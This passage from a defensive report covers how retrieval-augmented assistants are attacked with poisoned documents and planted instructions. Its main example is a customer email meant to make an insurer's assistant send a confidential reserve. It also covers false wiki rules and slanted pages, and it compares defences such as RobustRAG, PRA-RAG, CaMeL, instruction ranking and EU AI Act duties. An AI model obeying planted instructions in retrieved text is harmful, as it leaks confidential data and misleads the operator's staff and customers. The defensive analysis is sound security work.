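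RobustRAG does worse on questions that need several passages. When Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of it on HotpotQA under attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 1% of the questions and the right answer to only 5%. They used an aggressive setting and don't treat the result as typical. The underlying problem is still real, because neither the wiki nor the ticket alone shows whether a claim is late.

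The software can instead divide the passages into small groups and have the model answer from each group separately. With groups of three, Xiang and colleagues eliminated a loss of seven percentage points on one collection. But ten passages then form only four groups. Even if all four would otherwise give the same answer, the vote can withstand only one poisoned group, because two could produce a tie.

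RobustRAG adds a moderate delay, taking 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. Generating ten separate answers doesn't take ten times as long, because the model reads only one passage for each.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated answers by comparing passages before the model sees them. It converts every combination of, for example, two passages into a vector and finds the combination closest to the majority of the others. This requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poison. Ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21 if three are. On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

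Its guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the combined vector, but a small movement could still change the answer. For example, two passages that differ only in whether a deadline is "30 days" or "60 days" probably have almost the same vector. The method also targets false statements, not planted instructions.

### Teaching the model whose instructions count

To defend against planted instructions, developers can try to make the model treat retrieved text as information, not instructions. They can mark the text, as Microsoft does with Spotlighting. According to David C, even simple tags around outside content can make an attack harder. Developers can also train the model on examples in which a document contradicts the operator, and reward it for following the operator. This teaches the model to give the operator priority, then the user, then retrieved text.

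Neither method slows the assistant much or requires a change to the knowledge base, so there is little reason to leave them out. But they only make the assistant less likely to obey planted instructions, and they don't help against false evidence. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

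Success rates for such defences are only as reliable as the attacks used in testing. Xiang and colleagues warn that researchers often try a weak attack, report that it rarely succeeds, and later see a stronger attack overturn the result. Xu and colleagues single out RobustRAG and one other among the few defences that have been tested against an adaptive attack. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys. An insurer can ask a vendor whether its figures come from such a test.

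### Fixing the actions before reading the text

A more reliable approach is to decide what the assistant will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. David C cites a 2025 paper from Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this kind of design. The system it describes, CaMeL, works in three steps:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program of the actions it needs.
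2. A second model reads the retrieved text and returns pieces of information, such as a date or a summary. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against the company's rules before every action.

Suppose the claims manager asks the assistant to send a summary of a claim to a loss adjuster, and the customer's email contains an instruction to send the reserve to the customer. The model that reads the email may obey and put strange words in the summary, but it can't add a recipient because the program already names the adjuster.

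In the same year, Microsoft researchers published a related design based on information-flow control. Every piece of data carries one label for how confidential it is and another for how trustworthy its source is. When the assistant combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A summary of the reserve and the customer's email is therefore confidential and untrusted, and the software can refuse to send it outside or to let it determine the assistant's actions. Over a long task, nearly everything could end up with the strictest labels, leaving the assistant able to do very little. To limit this, the planning model can leave outside text in storage and refer to it without reading it.

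Some of the CaMeL researchers later co-wrote a paper that describes different designs for different situations. David C also reports a simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. At the insurer, an assistant reading a customer's email could then open only what the customer could open. This would protect the reserve, but the manager would no longer get a summary that includes both the email and the reserve.

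### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed inside the model. This view is compatible with designs that promise guarantees, which he also recommends, because those designs assume that the model can always be fooled.

The disagreement is about how much a guarantee covers. CaMeL's covers which actions the assistant takes and where data goes, but not whether the text is true. If the manager asks the assistant to tell a customer the deadline and the wiki page is false, the system will carry out the request correctly but send the wrong deadline. Someone also has to write the company's rules, and a rule that omits one kind of file leaves a gap. A sound design can still have faulty code, as ReLeak showed with Copilot's sandbox.

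Fixing a system's actions in advance also makes it less useful. Some requests, such as "do what this customer asks", make sense only if the action depends on the text the system reads. The system has to refuse these requests or ask the manager to approve each step.

David C's strongest argument for accepting such drawbacks is the history of SQL injection. The attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies will repeat this by building language models into most of their software before securing them. Design-level controls are easier to add before an assistant can send emails and approve payments. Because some risk remains even with these controls, he also recommends logging failed actions. Attackers usually need several attempts, so the failures may reveal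 an attack before it works.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Some companies in the EU will have a legal duty to make their AI systems resist manipulation. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the article as also requiring the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances.

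The article doesn't clearly cover poisoned documents. It mentions data poisoning, but the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, limits this to manipulation of the training data. A false wiki page that the assistant only retrieves is not training data, but it could count as an input designed to make the model err, or fall under the general duty to protect the system's outputs. An employee who misuses their own editing rights may not be an unauthorised third party. No regulator has had to decide these points, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

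The dates changed this year. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. There are now two dates for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Those with a use listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Those that are part of products under EU safety legislation, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

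An assistant that ranks job applicants from their CVs is high-risk under Annex III, which also lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that tells claims handlers about deadlines probably isn't high-risk. An insurer could therefore have two assistants that answer from the same wiki, with only one subject to the high-risk rules.

The meaning of "appropriate" is also unsettled. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply, but only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its author has since updated. The delay in writing the standards was one reason for postponing the dates.

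### Matching controls to harms

Few of these controls have results for all four kinds of harm, so many of the ratings below follow from how each control works and not from measurements:

| Control | False rule | Slant or refusal | Persona shift | Leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and signatures | Strong, unless the approver is dishonest or careless | Helps only if the page needs approval | Protects the style guide | Little help: the instruction can arrive in an email | Staff time and slower updates |
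| Separate index for outside text | Strong against outsiders | Keeps suppliers' text out of comparisons | Helps where the answer needs no outside text | Helps where the answer needs no outside text | Some questions need both indexes |
| Limit per source | Weak against one persuasive passage | Helps if one author wrote most of the passages | Little help | Little help | Fewer passages on narrow subjects |
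| Separate answers and a vote | Strong only with several honest passages | Weak: true complaints contradict nothing | May help if only one passage changes the tone | Helps, as each passage is read alone | Accuracy, delay and questions that need several passages |
| Marked text and ranked instructions | No help without an instruction | Helps against orders to refuse or recommend | Helps | Helps, without a guarantee | Low |
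| Actions fixed in advance | No help with the text of an answer | No help | No help | Strong where the rules cover the data and the exit | Some tasks become impossible |

The insurer should begin with approval and a separate index to protect against false rules, since both work even when only one accurate passage exists. To protect against leaks, it should combine fixed actions with the outbound controls that block images, links and network connections. None of these controls depends on recognising the poisoned document.

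Slant is the hardest harm to prevent. The employee who collected complaints about firm A was allowed to create a wiki page. Requiring approval for every page that compares suppliers would help only if the reviewer asked what the employee had left out. The complaint rates from the claims system therefore remain the better protection.
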